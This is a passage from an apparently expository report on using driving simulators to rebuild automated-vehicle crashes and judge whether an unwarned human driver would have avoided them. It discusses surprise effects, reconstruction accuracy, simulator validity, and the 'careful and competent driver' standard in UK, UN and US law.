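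Researchers will get only one clean measurement from each driver, because drivers react sooner once they have met the emergency. Engström, Ljung Aust and Viström (2010), in *Effects of working memory load and repeated scenario exposure on emergency braking performance*, had drivers follow a car that suddenly braked. According to Engström (2011), in *Understanding attention selection in driving*, each of the 40 drivers met the emergency six times, mixed with catch trials in which it did not happen. The second time, they lifted their foot off the accelerator 374 milliseconds sooner on average than the first, and a car at 30 mph travels 5 metres in that time. Counting backward in sevens while driving, a task meant to load the memory as a phone conversation does, slowed drivers by 178 milliseconds, about half the size of the change from having met the emergency once.

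Repetition also changes what people do before the emergency begins. In another experiment Engström describes, 48 drivers repeatedly passed through a junction where an oncoming car sometimes turned across their path. The drivers began to glance at the oncoming car more often. Many of those who had no mental arithmetic to do started braking before the car turned, or stared at it so long that they ignored other relevant information. In a replay of a crash, this would look like excellent conflict avoidance, although the drivers had learned it from the experiment, not from anything visible on the road.

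Such learning can mislead researchers. *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking* (Ljung Aust, Engström and Viström, 2013) tested a system that warns drivers of an impending collision. The warning had no effect the first time the car ahead braked, but strong effects once the event was familiar, apparently because drivers had learned to respond directly to the warning. Averaging all the runs would have shown a benefit that unsuspecting drivers did not get.

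### Hindsight in the people who judge

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. It can affect witnesses and investigators as well as the people in the simulator. In Olson and Sivak's 1986 experiment on unexpected obstacles, drivers had to return to the scene for part of the measurement and say where they had first seen the obstacle. According to Green's website, Visual Expert, they knew by then that it was there.

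An investigator who watches a crash video to decide when the danger became visible has the same problem. Someone who knows that a child will run out from behind a parked car will be watching that car, and may count the danger as visible from a glimpse of a shoe that no driver would have noticed. If the investigator then adds a standard response time to that moment, the estimate of when a human driver would have braked will be too early.

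A replay with unwarned drivers is less vulnerable to this error, because they have to find the child themselves and the investigators can compare outcomes. If someone does have to mark the moment, the investigators could show the recording to people who don't know how it ends, stop it at different points and ask what they think will happen next.

### Ways to preserve surprise

A cover story, which gives participants a false idea of what the experiment is about, worked in Landman and colleagues' experiment. None of the pilots expected an upset at that point, and they rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.4 when they knew about the stall. To support the story, the researchers included questions about disorientation in a questionnaire beforehand and didn't ask about surprise until both runs were over. Deception on this scale needs ethical approval, and it fails if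 earlier participants tell later ones what happens. Participants may also recognize the street if the crash has been in the news.

A long, uneventful drive lets people settle into their usual habits. In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers*, people drove their own cars on public roads for long enough to stop expecting anything unusual. Long drives make the test slow, since each person might drive for an hour to produce a few seconds of useful data. A drive that is too monotonous may also make people drowsy, which makes their results unsuitable if the automated vehicle is meant to be compared with an attentive driver.

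Limiting each person to one critical event prevents the learning that Engström and colleagues measured, but 40 unwarned responses then require 40 people, and comparing two approach speeds requires two groups. Studies of steering may not need this limit. *Driver behaviour in unexpected critical events and in repeated exposures* found that truck drivers kept most of their steering characteristics when they met an emergency again, whereas braking behavior generally changes with repetition.

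Later runs can still be useful if investigators keep them separate from the first, unwarned run. They can tell the same driver exactly what will happen and run the scenario again. If the driver stops only when warned, surprise probably explains the failure to stop the first time, although practice would also have helped on the second run.

Decoys are events that look as if they might become dangerous but don't, such as a pedestrian who walks to the curb and waits. They keep participants from treating the first pedestrian they see as the start of the test. But decoys are less effective at hiding that something is going to happen than at hiding which event matters, and many decoys in one drive would put participants on guard. In Engström and colleagues' experiment, people still responded faster the second time despite the catch trials.

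A driving simulator study shows the limits of decoys. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people supervise a partially automated car that steered toward a motorcyclist unless they intervened. A second, harmless motorcyclist served as a decoy, and the researchers varied the positions of both. But they had told participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight automated drives. That was reasonable for studying how people experience responsibility and control, but we would learn little from the same design about how an unsuspecting driver responds to a motorcyclist.

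Drivers can still be surprised when they have some idea of what might happen. Somebody passing a school at drop-off time has good reason to expect children, and Koopman's criticism of Waymo is based on this. The simulated street should therefore include the school signs, the parked cars and the children on the sidewalk. Investigators need to remove only the expectation that comes from taking part in a test.

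### Why a fixed delay is crude

It is hard to allow for surprise with a fixed delay, because response time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up. Still, it would be cheaper to brief every driver and add a delay, as the NTSB did when it added 35 seconds to one of the Flight 1549 runs.

Markkula and colleagues used recordings of real traffic to study when drivers brake, starting from 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which one vehicle was closing on another from behind. They measured urgency as the rate at which the image of the vehicle ahead grows on the driver's retina, divided by the size of that image. At a steady closing speed, this ratio is roughly one divided by the seconds left before the collision, so 0.2 per second means that about five seconds remain. Drivers typically began braking less than a second after the ratio reached certain levels, and they reacted faster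 in more urgent situations.

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver always brakes half a second after the ratio reaches 0.2. The driver is 30 metres behind another car and travelling at the same speed. If the car ahead brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the ratio reaches 0.2 after 0.9 seconds and the driver brakes 1.4 seconds after the brake lights come on. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the ratio reaches 0.2 after 2.4 seconds and the driver brakes after 2.9 seconds. The driver responds to the ratio equally quickly in both cases, but the response time measured from the brake lights is about twice as long in the second, so no single delay after the brake lights is right for both.

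Pedestrians differ in the same way. One who runs out from behind a van gives the driver almost all of the evidence at once, while one who drifts toward the curb looking at a phone gives it gradually. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022), by researchers at Waymo, makes a similar objection to response times from controlled experiments. Waymo's own driver models start from surprise.

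Adding a delay also assumes that surprised people do the same things as prepared people, only later. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, 16 pilots began by lowering the nose when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. Delaying the prepared pilots' actions by two seconds would not have reproduced the surprised pilots' mistakes. A delay would also not remove the extra glances and early braking of a driver who is waiting for something to happen.

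Delays are still useful for answering a narrower question. By trying several, investigators can find out how late a driver could have braked and still avoided the crash.

### Whether people drive normally in a simulator

Even with a good cover story, participants know that somebody is recording them, and this may make them unusually alert. They also know that nobody can get hurt, which may make them careless.

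There are signs of the first problem in aviation. Pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during takeoff as an engine failure, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a simulator study published in 2026, included extra scenarios designed to surprise pilots because surprising enough of them was expected to be difficult. The problem may be smaller for drivers, who spend much less time in simulators and have no routine of simulated emergencies to remember.

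Instructions can also change how people drive. In the experiment with 48 drivers, people who were counting backward weaved less than those who weren't, but this difference disappeared among drivers told to stay close to the center of the lane. People who think the test is about driving skill may make a similar effort without being told. It is safer to ask people to drive as they normally would and not to mention crashes.

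The evidence that drivers are careless in simulators is mixed. Engström's thesis compares motorway driving in a real car, a fixed simulator and a moving one. A task that repeatedly took drivers' eyes off the road made them weave significantly more in the fixed simulator, and there was a strong tendency towards the same effect in the moving one, but not in the real car. Perhaps drivers tolerated more drifting in the simulators because it was harmless, although simulators also give less sense of the car's motion, which could explain the weaving too. Drivers slowed down in all three settings, so they were not indifferent to the risk.

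The pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment took their stalls seriously. Their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute, whether or not they expected the stall. But they rated their anxiety at only 3.3 out of 10 for the expected stall and 4.1 for the surprise stall. Mental effort can also raise the pulse, so the increase doesn't prove that they felt in danger.

A driver who brakes late in a simulator may have misjudged the distance on the screen rather than been careless. *Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior* examines how errors in judging distance, speed and acceleration affect how people stop, and notes that drivers in most simulators can sense that the car does not respond as they expect.

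Investigators should not assume that alertness and carelessness will cancel out, because they may affect different parts of the test. Alert participants would respond sooner to the pedestrian, while careless ones might approach too fast. Approach speed is easier to check, because investigators can compare it with the speed of ordinary traffic on the real street. They can compare braking with recordings from outside the laboratory, like those Markkula and colleagues used, but these contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out drivers who responded early enough to avoid both.

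## How can a road crash be rebuilt so that a person can drive it?

Keeping the drivers unaware achieves little if the simulated pedestrian steps out a metre too far away or the brakes feel like another car's. Investigators first have to work out where everyone was at each moment. They then have to recreate the street so that it looks right from the driver's seat, and decide how the other road users will behave when someone new is driving. An automated vehicle's recordings make the first task much easier than it is after an ordinary crash, but they only partly help with the other two. Comparisons with real cars suggest that simulators are better at showing when people respond than how many of them crash.

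### What investigators have to work with

An automated vehicle typically records images from several cameras, distances from lidar (which times the reflections of laser pulses), and distances and relative speeds from radar. It also logs its own position, speed, steering and braking. Investigators can use these recordings to track a pedestrian's movements many times a second, and can use the lidar data to measure parked cars, curbs and buildings.

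After an ordinary crash, the people rebuilding it may have only the damage, the debris, some skid marks and perhaps a bystander's video. Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores a short stretch of data from around the time of a crash. It collects at least 15 data points, according to *Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Holland and Sargolzaei, 2020), but these describe the car and not any pedestrian involved. Reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers, such as those Waymo used to test its own system, usually have to start from this kind of evidence.

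Public crash reports contain even less. Holland and Sargolzaei built a prototype that took the coordinates of an automated vehicle's crash and downloaded the surrounding roads from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They still had to turn the written description of the crash into movements by hand. A street map also doesn't show which vehicles were parked there at the time.

Even a full sensor log has gaps. A child behind a van does not appear in the log until a sensor has a clear view of the child, so investigators have to infer the child's earlier path. They should work from the raw recordings as well as the list of objects the vehicle's software identified, because a mistake in that list may have caused the crash.

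### Small errors can change the verdict

Investigators can estimate speed from a skid mark. A car that skids to a stop over a distance *s* was travelling at

v = √(2μgs),

where μ is the friction between the tires and the road and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 15-metre skid, the answer is 32 mph if μ is 0.7 and 34 mph if it is 0.8.

Investigators can estimate a car's speed from video by marking its position against fixed objects in two frames and dividing the distance by the time between them. If they misplace the car by 25 centimetres in opposite directions at the start and end of a half-second interval, the speed will be wrong by 1 metre per second, or about 2 mph. A longer interval reduces this error but hides any braking within it. Recordings from different devices also need a common clock. If two of them are a tenth of a second out of sync, a car travelling at 25 mph will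 be 1.1 metres out of place relative to the pedestrian.

These errors can greatly change the result. In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out 20 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, and a driver who responded in 1 second hit them at about 3 mph. At 19 metres, the car would have hit them at about 9 mph, and at 21 metres it would have stopped in time. An error of 1 mph in the car's speed has much the same effect. Investigators who replay only their best estimate may therefore get a clear result even when the evidence is too uncertain to support one.

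When the records of a crash are incomplete, one option is to replay several versions of it. *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment* (Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2023) describes a study based on German police reports that did not include speeds. The researchers used another crash database to choose three possible values for each road user's driving speed, collision speed and deceleration. This gave up to 729 (3⁶) versions of a crash between two road users, and the researchers kept only those that still ended in a collision. Investigators who know more about a crash can also reject versions with the wrong point of impact or the wrong damage.

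A computer can run all 729 versions with a range of response times and show which uncertainties affect the outcome. People can then drive a few versions that cover that range, because nobody could recruit enough unwarned drivers to test all 729.

Wimmer and colleagues use the word "baseline" for the simulated events against which researchers compare a new technology, and they sort the ways of making one into three approaches:

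- Approach A uses real events as recorded or reconstructed.
- Approach B starts from real events but adds missing details or varies uncertain ones.
- Approach C uses statistics about many events to create artificial ones.

To judge a single crash, investigators would start with approach A and move to B where the evidence is uncertain. Approach C could show how well people drive in crashes of the same general type, but it has no direct link to the crash in dispute.

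Approach A is also limited by how short crash files are. Those in a widely used German database cover up to five seconds, in which a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres. An automated vehicle's log can go back much further, so investigators have more freedom to choose when the replay starts.

### The view from the driver's seat

To drive a rebuilt crash, a person must be shown the street from the right place, whereas a computer replay can run with only positions and a rule for when the pedestrian becomes visible.

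Suppose a vehicle's roof lidar is 2 metres above the road, a driver's eyes would be at 1.2 metres, and a parked car 1.5 metres tall is 10 metres ahead. The lidar's line of sight over the car drops to 1.2 metres, roughly the height of a seven-year-old, 6 metres past the car. The lidar can therefore detect a child standing beyond that point, but the driver can't see the child over the car. The driver may be able to see the child through the car's windows, so investigators should not model parked cars as solid boxes.

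At 25 mph, a few metres' difference in where the child becomes visible can change a driver's time to respond by several tenths of a second. Showing people the view from the roof would therefore hold the automated vehicle to a standard that no driver in an ordinary seat could meet. The simulator's windshield pillars also need to be in the right place, because they can hide a pedestrian. Drivers lean to look around them, so ideally the picture should shift as the driver's head moves.

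Screens cannot reproduce the full brightness of a low sun or oncoming headlights. A camera's exposure settings can also make a dark street look darker or lighter than it did to a person, so investigators should measure the light at the scene, at the same hour and in similar weather. Resolution also limits the detail a driver can see. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) used three screens, each 2,560 pixels wide, to cover 160 degrees. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 40 metres away would be about 34 pixels across on these screens, enough for a driver to see the person but perhaps not which way they are looking.

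The simulation also has to include the rest of the street. TRL, a British transport research organization that has run simulator trials for collision investigators, says the number of stimuli around a driver can influence their reaction. A child is easier to notice on an empty street than among parked cars, signs and other children.

Modelers can build the street by hand from photographs and measurements. Neural rendering can save much of this work. Software fits a three-dimensional model of the scene to the vehicle's camera images and lidar data, and produces images from places where there was no camera, such as the driver's seat. One method, the neural radiance field, uses a neural network to calculate the color and density at each point in space. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of colored, semi-transparent blobs, which a computer can draw fast enough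 for a person to drive through the scene.

These methods work best close to the path the cameras took. A driver who swerves into the next lane may see surfaces that no camera recorded, and the picture can blur or break up during the emergency. Some software fills such gaps with plausible guesses, which could add or remove something that would have warned the driver. Investigators need to know which parts of the picture come from recordings and to compare the rest with photographs of the scene. They also have to separate people and vehicles from the background so that they can move differently in the replay than they did in the recording.

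### Brakes that feel right

In the 20-metre example, braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 7 is enough to avoid the pedestrian. A simulator with unrealistic brakes could therefore change the result even if everybody responded at the right time.

McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000) connected real antilock braking hardware to a simulated Ford Taurus to study how drivers use antilock brakes (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*). They compared the simulated car's stops with those of a real Chrysler Concorde that had the same type of brake controller and found similar decelerations. Because the cars were different models, the comparison showed only that the simulated braking was plausible. Investigators of a particular crash could test the model of vehicle involved on the same kind of surface as at the crash site.

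The simulator's brake pedal must also take about as much force to press as a real car's. *Beyond Basics* compares two volunteers' driving in a simulator and on real roads. It attributes high decelerations in the simulator to brakes that needed much less force than a real car's and to the lack of any sensation of motion. Two drivers are too few to show how large the effect usually is, but investigators can measure pedal force directly.

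### Whether the other road users should react

The simplest replay makes everyone except the new driver follow their recorded path. This works badly if the driver approaches at a different speed.

Suppose an ADS is travelling at 25 mph and is 100 metres from where a child will cross. The child runs into its path after 8.6 seconds and needs 0.8 seconds to get clear. The vehicle arrives after just under 9 seconds and hits the child. In the replay, a human driver covers the same 100 metres at 22.5 mph and arrives a second later. If the child keeps running at the same speed, the child has been out of the way for half a second by then. An attentive driver would probably have braked hard on seeing a child run across less than 14 metres ahead, but a driver who did not react at all would also have missed the child. Because there was no conflict, the replay cannot be used to judge how well this driver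 handles one.

Crediting the driver with avoiding the crash would be generous, because the slower car would have been the one at risk of hitting the child if the child had run out a second later. The dependable benefit of driving more slowly is a shorter stopping distance, which investigators can measure only if the child runs out in front of the approaching car.

They can arrange the meeting by making the child run when the car is a set distance or time away. McGehee and colleagues did this with a simulated Buick, which pulled out when the participant was either 2.5 or 3 seconds from the intersection at their current speed. The method assumes that the other person's timing depended on the car's. That is plausible for a pedestrian who looked at the car and misjudged the gap, but a child chasing a ball would probably have run at the same moment wherever the car was. Investigators could report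 both how many drivers would have met the child with the original timing and how many stopped when the timing guaranteed a meeting.

If the driver brakes early, a car behind that keeps to its recorded path may hit the driver's car or pass straight through it. Wimmer and colleagues note that following recorded paths is no longer sufficient once the driver's behavior changes, and that a more sophisticated model is needed.

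A model that makes other road users react adds its own assumptions. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier programs for generating simulated crashes. The simulated vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict, whereas drivers in real crashes increasingly braked as the impact approached. Their own program, CrashSim, uses patterns from real crashes and came closer to this behavior. But only a small part of the available crash data includes paths complete enough to train such models directly. Even a program that produces realistic crashes in general doesn't show what one particular child would have done if the car had slowed down.

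The simulated behavior must also do more than look human. Woo and Ahn (2024), in *How to Evaluate Human-likeness of Interaction-aware Driver Models*, showed 92 people videos of a car cutting in and asked whether a human was driving. They said yes 69% of the time when a person was driving, 35% for a simple rule-based program and 74% for a program that had optimized its decisions in advance. People judged the optimized program to be human about as often as the real driver, but the videos showed ordinary cut-ins, and a program can look natural in those and still do the wrong thing in an emergency.

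Woo and Ahn also linked two simulators so that a second person could drive the other car. This avoids the need for a model, but the second driver will drive slightly differently each time, so participants would no longer face the same event.

Replaying other people's recorded paths is easiest to defend over the last moments before the impact, because they would have little time to respond if the new driver's car started to move differently. With half a second left, a pedestrian could hardly react. With ten seconds, the pedestrian is much less likely to move as recorded, so investigators could try a few possible responses, such as stopping, running on or stepping back, and see whether the verdict changes.

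### How closely simulator driving matches real emergencies

A simulator has relative validity if differences between conditions are in the same direction as on the road. For example, if people respond later to a pedestrian at dusk than at noon in a real car, they also do so in the simulator. It has absolute validity if the values themselves, such as response times, match those on the road.

Relative validity is enough to show that a slower approach or a clearer view would have helped. Judging the automated vehicle's part in a crash requires absolute validity, at least for response times and braking, because investigators compare how people drive in a simulator with how the vehicle drove on a real street. If simulator drivers all respond 0.3 seconds sooner than they would on the road, more of them will stop in time, and the automated vehicle will look worse than it should.

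McGehee and colleagues found equivalent reaction times in a simulator and on a test track. The full report on the track experiments, Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, allows more of the results to be compared. Both experiments used cover stories, and each driver met the emergency once. In the simulator, a car pulled out from the right and blocked part of the lane. On the track, a driver in another car used fishing line to pull a life-size picture of a car, printed on foam, into the intersection.

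| | Simulator | Dry test track |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 120 | 192 |
| Speed limit | 45 or 55 mph | 45 mph |
| Average time to accelerator release | 0.97 s | 1.19 s |
| Average time to first steering | 1.65 s | 1.65 s |
| Steered before braking | 17% | 49% |
| Crashed | 35% | About 40% |

The steering times may be identical partly by coincidence. On the track, the person pulling the foam car took an average of 0.13 seconds to react to the signal, and the researchers apparently started timing participants from the switch that triggered the signal. Subtracting 0.13 seconds from the track results would bring the accelerator times within a tenth of a second of each other, but the steering times would then differ by about as much. A car travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second at 45 mph.

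The large difference in how many people steered first may also be misleading. The simulator study timed braking from when the foot was over the pedal, while the track study timed it from when the brake lights came on. On the track, the average driver started braking and steering within about 0.15 seconds of each other, so a small change in how braking is defined could reverse the order for many people.

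The crash rates in the table are harder to compare than they look. At 45 mph in the simulator, 22% of drivers with antilock brakes and 40% of those with conventional brakes crashed. If the groups were the planned size, that is about 28% overall, compared with about 40% on the track. Chance or a different mix of brakes could explain the difference, but 12 percentage points could easily affect a verdict that depends on whether most people would have avoided a crash.

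NHTSA's *Forward Collision Warning Requirements Project Task 4 Final Report* gives a stronger reason for caution. Seventy-two drivers approached a slower, braking or stationary vehicle in the National Advanced Driving Simulator in Iowa, which has a full car inside a dome that can move across a 64-foot-square area. The researchers told them to brake or steer at the last second, then compared the results with test-track data from drivers who had approached a mock-up of the back of a car.

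Braking times matched best when the vehicle ahead braked hard or the speed difference was large. Steering matched less well. Where the results differed, the simulator drivers usually acted earlier. The researchers thought the visual display was partly responsible, since the differences were greatest when the image of the vehicle ahead was growing slowly. The simulator drivers' peak decelerations were also nearly always lower, so the researchers advised that "crash rates should not be used as a metric" in future rear-end crash research in the simulator.

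These drivers knew what they had to do, so the results may not carry over to a sudden, unexpected pedestrian. But the advice poses a problem for a replay whose main result is the share of drivers who crash. One alternative is to measure in the simulator when people begin to brake, then use braking tests in real cars to calculate the stop. That would remove errors caused by the simulator's brakes, but not errors in the response time, and it would not work well for drivers who steer.

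Gemonet and colleagues did surprise their drivers. Twenty-eight people drove a real Citroën around a private circuit at a steady speed, and twice a metre-wide gym ball crossed the road just in front of them. A few weeks later, the same people drove a simulated version in what they thought was a separate study. Another 13 people drove only in the simulator, so that the researchers could check whether having met the ball on the track made a difference.

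Speed and heart rate were much the same in both settings until the ball appeared. Drivers then braked 20% more often in the simulator. Their heart rates rose by about five beats per minute in the real car, but the researchers found no such stress reaction in the simulator. Normal driving in a simulator is therefore not good evidence that people will react normally to an emergency there. The ball may have exaggerated the difference, since drivers in a real car might reasonably choose to hit a ball rather than brake hard, but would not choose to hit a child.

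*Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026), which used eight professional truck drivers in a simulator with a motion platform, describes fully lifelike behavior as a condition "obviously not met in any driving simulator". Investigators can work with an imperfect match if they know the size and direction of the error. If a simulator makes people brake a little too early and most of them still hit the pedestrian, correcting the error would strengthen the conclusion that the crash was hard to avoid.

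### Checks that a replay should pass

1. The original inputs reproduce the original crash. When investigators feed the vehicle's recorded steering, acceleration and braking into the simulation, it should hit the same person at the same point, at close to the recorded speed. Wimmer and colleagues strongly recommend re-simulating the original event in the same software as the alternative, so that differences between programs don't look like differences between drivers.
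2. The pedestrian becomes visible at the right moment. Investigators can put a camera at the height of a driver's eyes in the same model of vehicle, take it to the scene and compare its view with the simulator's.
3. The simulated car stops and turns like the real one. Its stopping distances, pedal force and steering response should match measurements from the same model, on a similar surface.
4. People in this simulator respond as they do in a real car. Investigators can have a separate group of unwarned drivers meet an event that other people have already faced on a test track, using the same definitions of when the event starts and when braking begins. They can then allow for any difference when they judge the crash.
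5. The verdict survives the uncertainty. It should stay the same across the plausible range of speeds, distances and reactions by other road users. If moving the pedestrian by a metre changes it, the investigators should report that the evidence does not settle whether a human would have avoided the crash.

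## Which human driver should be the yardstick?

Even when a replay passes all of these checks, its result can depend on who drives. A company could truthfully say that its vehicle did better than the average human in a crash that a careful human would have avoided. British law and the new United Nations rules both use a careful and competent driver as the standard, but neither specifies how slowly that driver would pass a school.

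### One crash and five yardsticks

Suppose an ADS passes a school at 25 mph, the speed limit, while parents are dropping off children. A child runs out from behind a van 18 metres ahead. The ADS takes 1.2 seconds to start braking, slows at 7 metres per second squared and hits the child at 17 mph. The table shows how five kinds of human driver might have done. Their speeds and response times are invented, and any driver who brakes slows at the same rate as the ADS.

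| Yardstick | Approach speed | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all drivers, a fifth of whom are distracted and never brake | 25 mph | 1.5 s for the rest | Hits the child at 24 mph on average |
| Ordinary driver, sober and attentive | 25 mph | 1.5 s | Hits the child at 23 mph |
| Ideal driver who never looks away | 25 mph | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 12 mph |
| Careful and competent driver | 18 mph | 1.5 s | Stops 1.3 metres short |
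| Professional driver | 15 mph | 1.2 s | Stops 6.7 metres short |

The ADS did better than the first two and worse than the other three. If it had responded in 0.9 seconds, it would have hit the child at 8 mph. That beats the ideal driver, but the careful driver still wouldn't have hit the child, despite responding much more slowly. So the ideal driver isn't simply a stricter version of the careful one.

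The comparison with the careful driver depends heavily on that driver's assumed speed of 18 mph. With the same response time, a driver going slower than about 19 mph would stop before hitting the child, but a driver going 20 mph would hit the child at 9 mph. At about 22.5 mph, the driver would hit the child as fast as the ADS did. Investigators can't say whether the ADS did worse than a careful driver until they decide how fast a careful driver would have been going.

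### The case for each driver

Automated vehicles replace the average driver, at least if they take over a cross-section of all driving. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in a transport newsletter, points out that while we hold out for a higher standard, people who may be drunk or exhausted drive miles that a safer-than-average machine could have driven. But when judging a single crash, comparing the vehicle with the average driver gives it credit for being sober. Koopman and the law professor William Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), warn that total risk can fall while some of it shifts from one group to another. For example, a fleet could save the lives of many drunk drivers and still be more dangerous for pedestrians.

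Most people who ask whether a human would have avoided the crash probably have in mind an ordinary driver who is sober and attentive. Investigators can also find plenty of such drivers. But attentive people have careless habits, and if nearly everyone takes the school street at 25 mph, then 25 mph is acceptable by this yardstick.

The careful and competent driver standard fixes that problem because it describes how people ought to drive. But it is hard to know what the standard requires before anything has gone wrong. Changing Lanes warns that if regulators define reasonable behavior only in retrospect, every crash will become proof that the vehicle should have been more careful. The newsletter does not accept this as an excuse for a vehicle outside a school at drop-off time, where any experienced driver would notice the double-parked cars and children. It suggests that regulators set fixed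 requirements for such places and, elsewhere, commit to not automatically treating a bad outcome as evidence of fault. Fixed requirements would help near schools and construction sites, but many crashes happen on streets where the danger is less obvious.

A professional driver is the natural comparison for a robotaxi, which does a taxi driver's job. Changing Lanes notes that people judge a bus driver who hits a student more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same. The newsletter treats Koopman's careful driver and the professional as the same standard, but they can differ. A taxi driver who earns more by finishing trips quickly has a reason to hurry that a careful amateur lacks. A vehicle could also fail a professional standard despite driving better than nearly everybody on the road. In an extreme case, which Changing Lanes considers unlikely, companies might avoid difficult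 streets by running robotaxis only on wide boulevards after midnight.

If the yardstick is an ideal driver, nobody can blame the result on a human lapse. Machines don't get tired, so it is reasonable to compare them with a person who doesn't either. Waymo said in 2022 that its NIEON model represented a level of performance that "doesn't exist in the human population". That makes the model a demanding standard, but it also means that investigators can't recruit anyone to check it against. A standard based on perfect attention during an emergency also doesn't account for how fast the driver approached.

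### British law

British law already holds human drivers to the standard of a "careful and competent" driver, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. People commit careless driving if they fall below the standard expected of such a driver, and dangerous driving if they fall far below it.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends the "careful and competent" driver standard to automated vehicles. The transport secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard", which the transport secretary must judge with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they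 would otherwise be.

The Act doesn't define a careful and competent driver. It also sets this standard for authorized vehicles in general, so one crash that a careful driver would have avoided doesn't show that a fleet has fallen below the standard. But the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw an authorization after a single traffic infraction by a vehicle.

None of this was in force in June 2026, and the power to authorize vehicles cannot be used until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. The government published a draft on June 17, 2026, and took comments until September 9. It plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

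The draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one could delay vehicles that would make the roads safer. It states that careful and competent drivers are better than average, because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers as well as skilled drivers who are not always careful.

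The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because early deployments will be too small to test whether vehicles meet one. It instead proposes ten principles, most of them about behavior. Two apply directly to the school street: vehicles should predict hazards and respond to them proactively, and they should adapt to road conditions.

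Under the tenth principle, human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This describes the ordinary attentive driver in the table, who obeyed the speed limit and hit the child at 23 mph. A company could use a representative sample of such drivers and still learn little about whether its vehicle anticipated the hazard. The final statement would be clearer if it also required the comparison drivers to be careful.

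The public seems to expect a lot of a careful driver. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Before the workshops, 38% of those surveyed considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles. Afterwards 73% did, largely because the organizers had explained that the standard was well above average. But participants disagreed about how far above average it was. Some put it at the top 5% of drivers, and one thought half of all drivers already met it.

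When researchers described road incidents to them, participants rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse what happened and usually assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. Hindsight may explain some of this, since participants knew how each incident ended. Replaying such a crash in a simulator could show them how often unwarned drivers avoid it.

### The United Nations rules

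In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for a new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. No. 185 is not yet law. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027, six months after the UN's notice of July 30 (United Nations, 2026).

The new regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". The older regulation on lane keeping contains formulas for how its model driver responds. The new one relies more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Officials contrasted this approach with strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs'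 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Manufacturers would have considerable freedom to choose their own yardstick under a proposed text for the official guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. They would be asked to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They could compare the ADS with a reference driver, check it against a list of behaviors, or do both, and no approach is presumed better. The forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

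This flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers both motorway trucks and city robotaxis. It also lets two manufacturers claim to match a careful and competent driver while using benchmark drivers who would behave quite differently near the same school.

### The reasonable driver in American law

NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments on an update until July 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. In the United States, the human yardstick therefore comes mainly from negligence law, which courts apply after somebody has been hurt. Drivers are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances, even if they are nervous beginners.

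Many courts make allowances for a driver who faces a sudden emergency, but not if the driver's own carelessness created it. A replay that begins when the child appears leaves out the driving before that moment, so it can answer only part of the legal question. Courts also generally treat common practice as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. Even if 35 of 40 test drivers passed the school at 25 mph, a jury could decide that all 35 were going too fast.

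An ADS isn't a person, so someone injured in a crash may have to sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, which can require expensive expert analysis of the software. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called a "computer driver". People could then sue the manufacturer for how its system drove, much as they would sue a human driver. The manufacturer could argue, as a human driver could, that the injured person was partly to blame.

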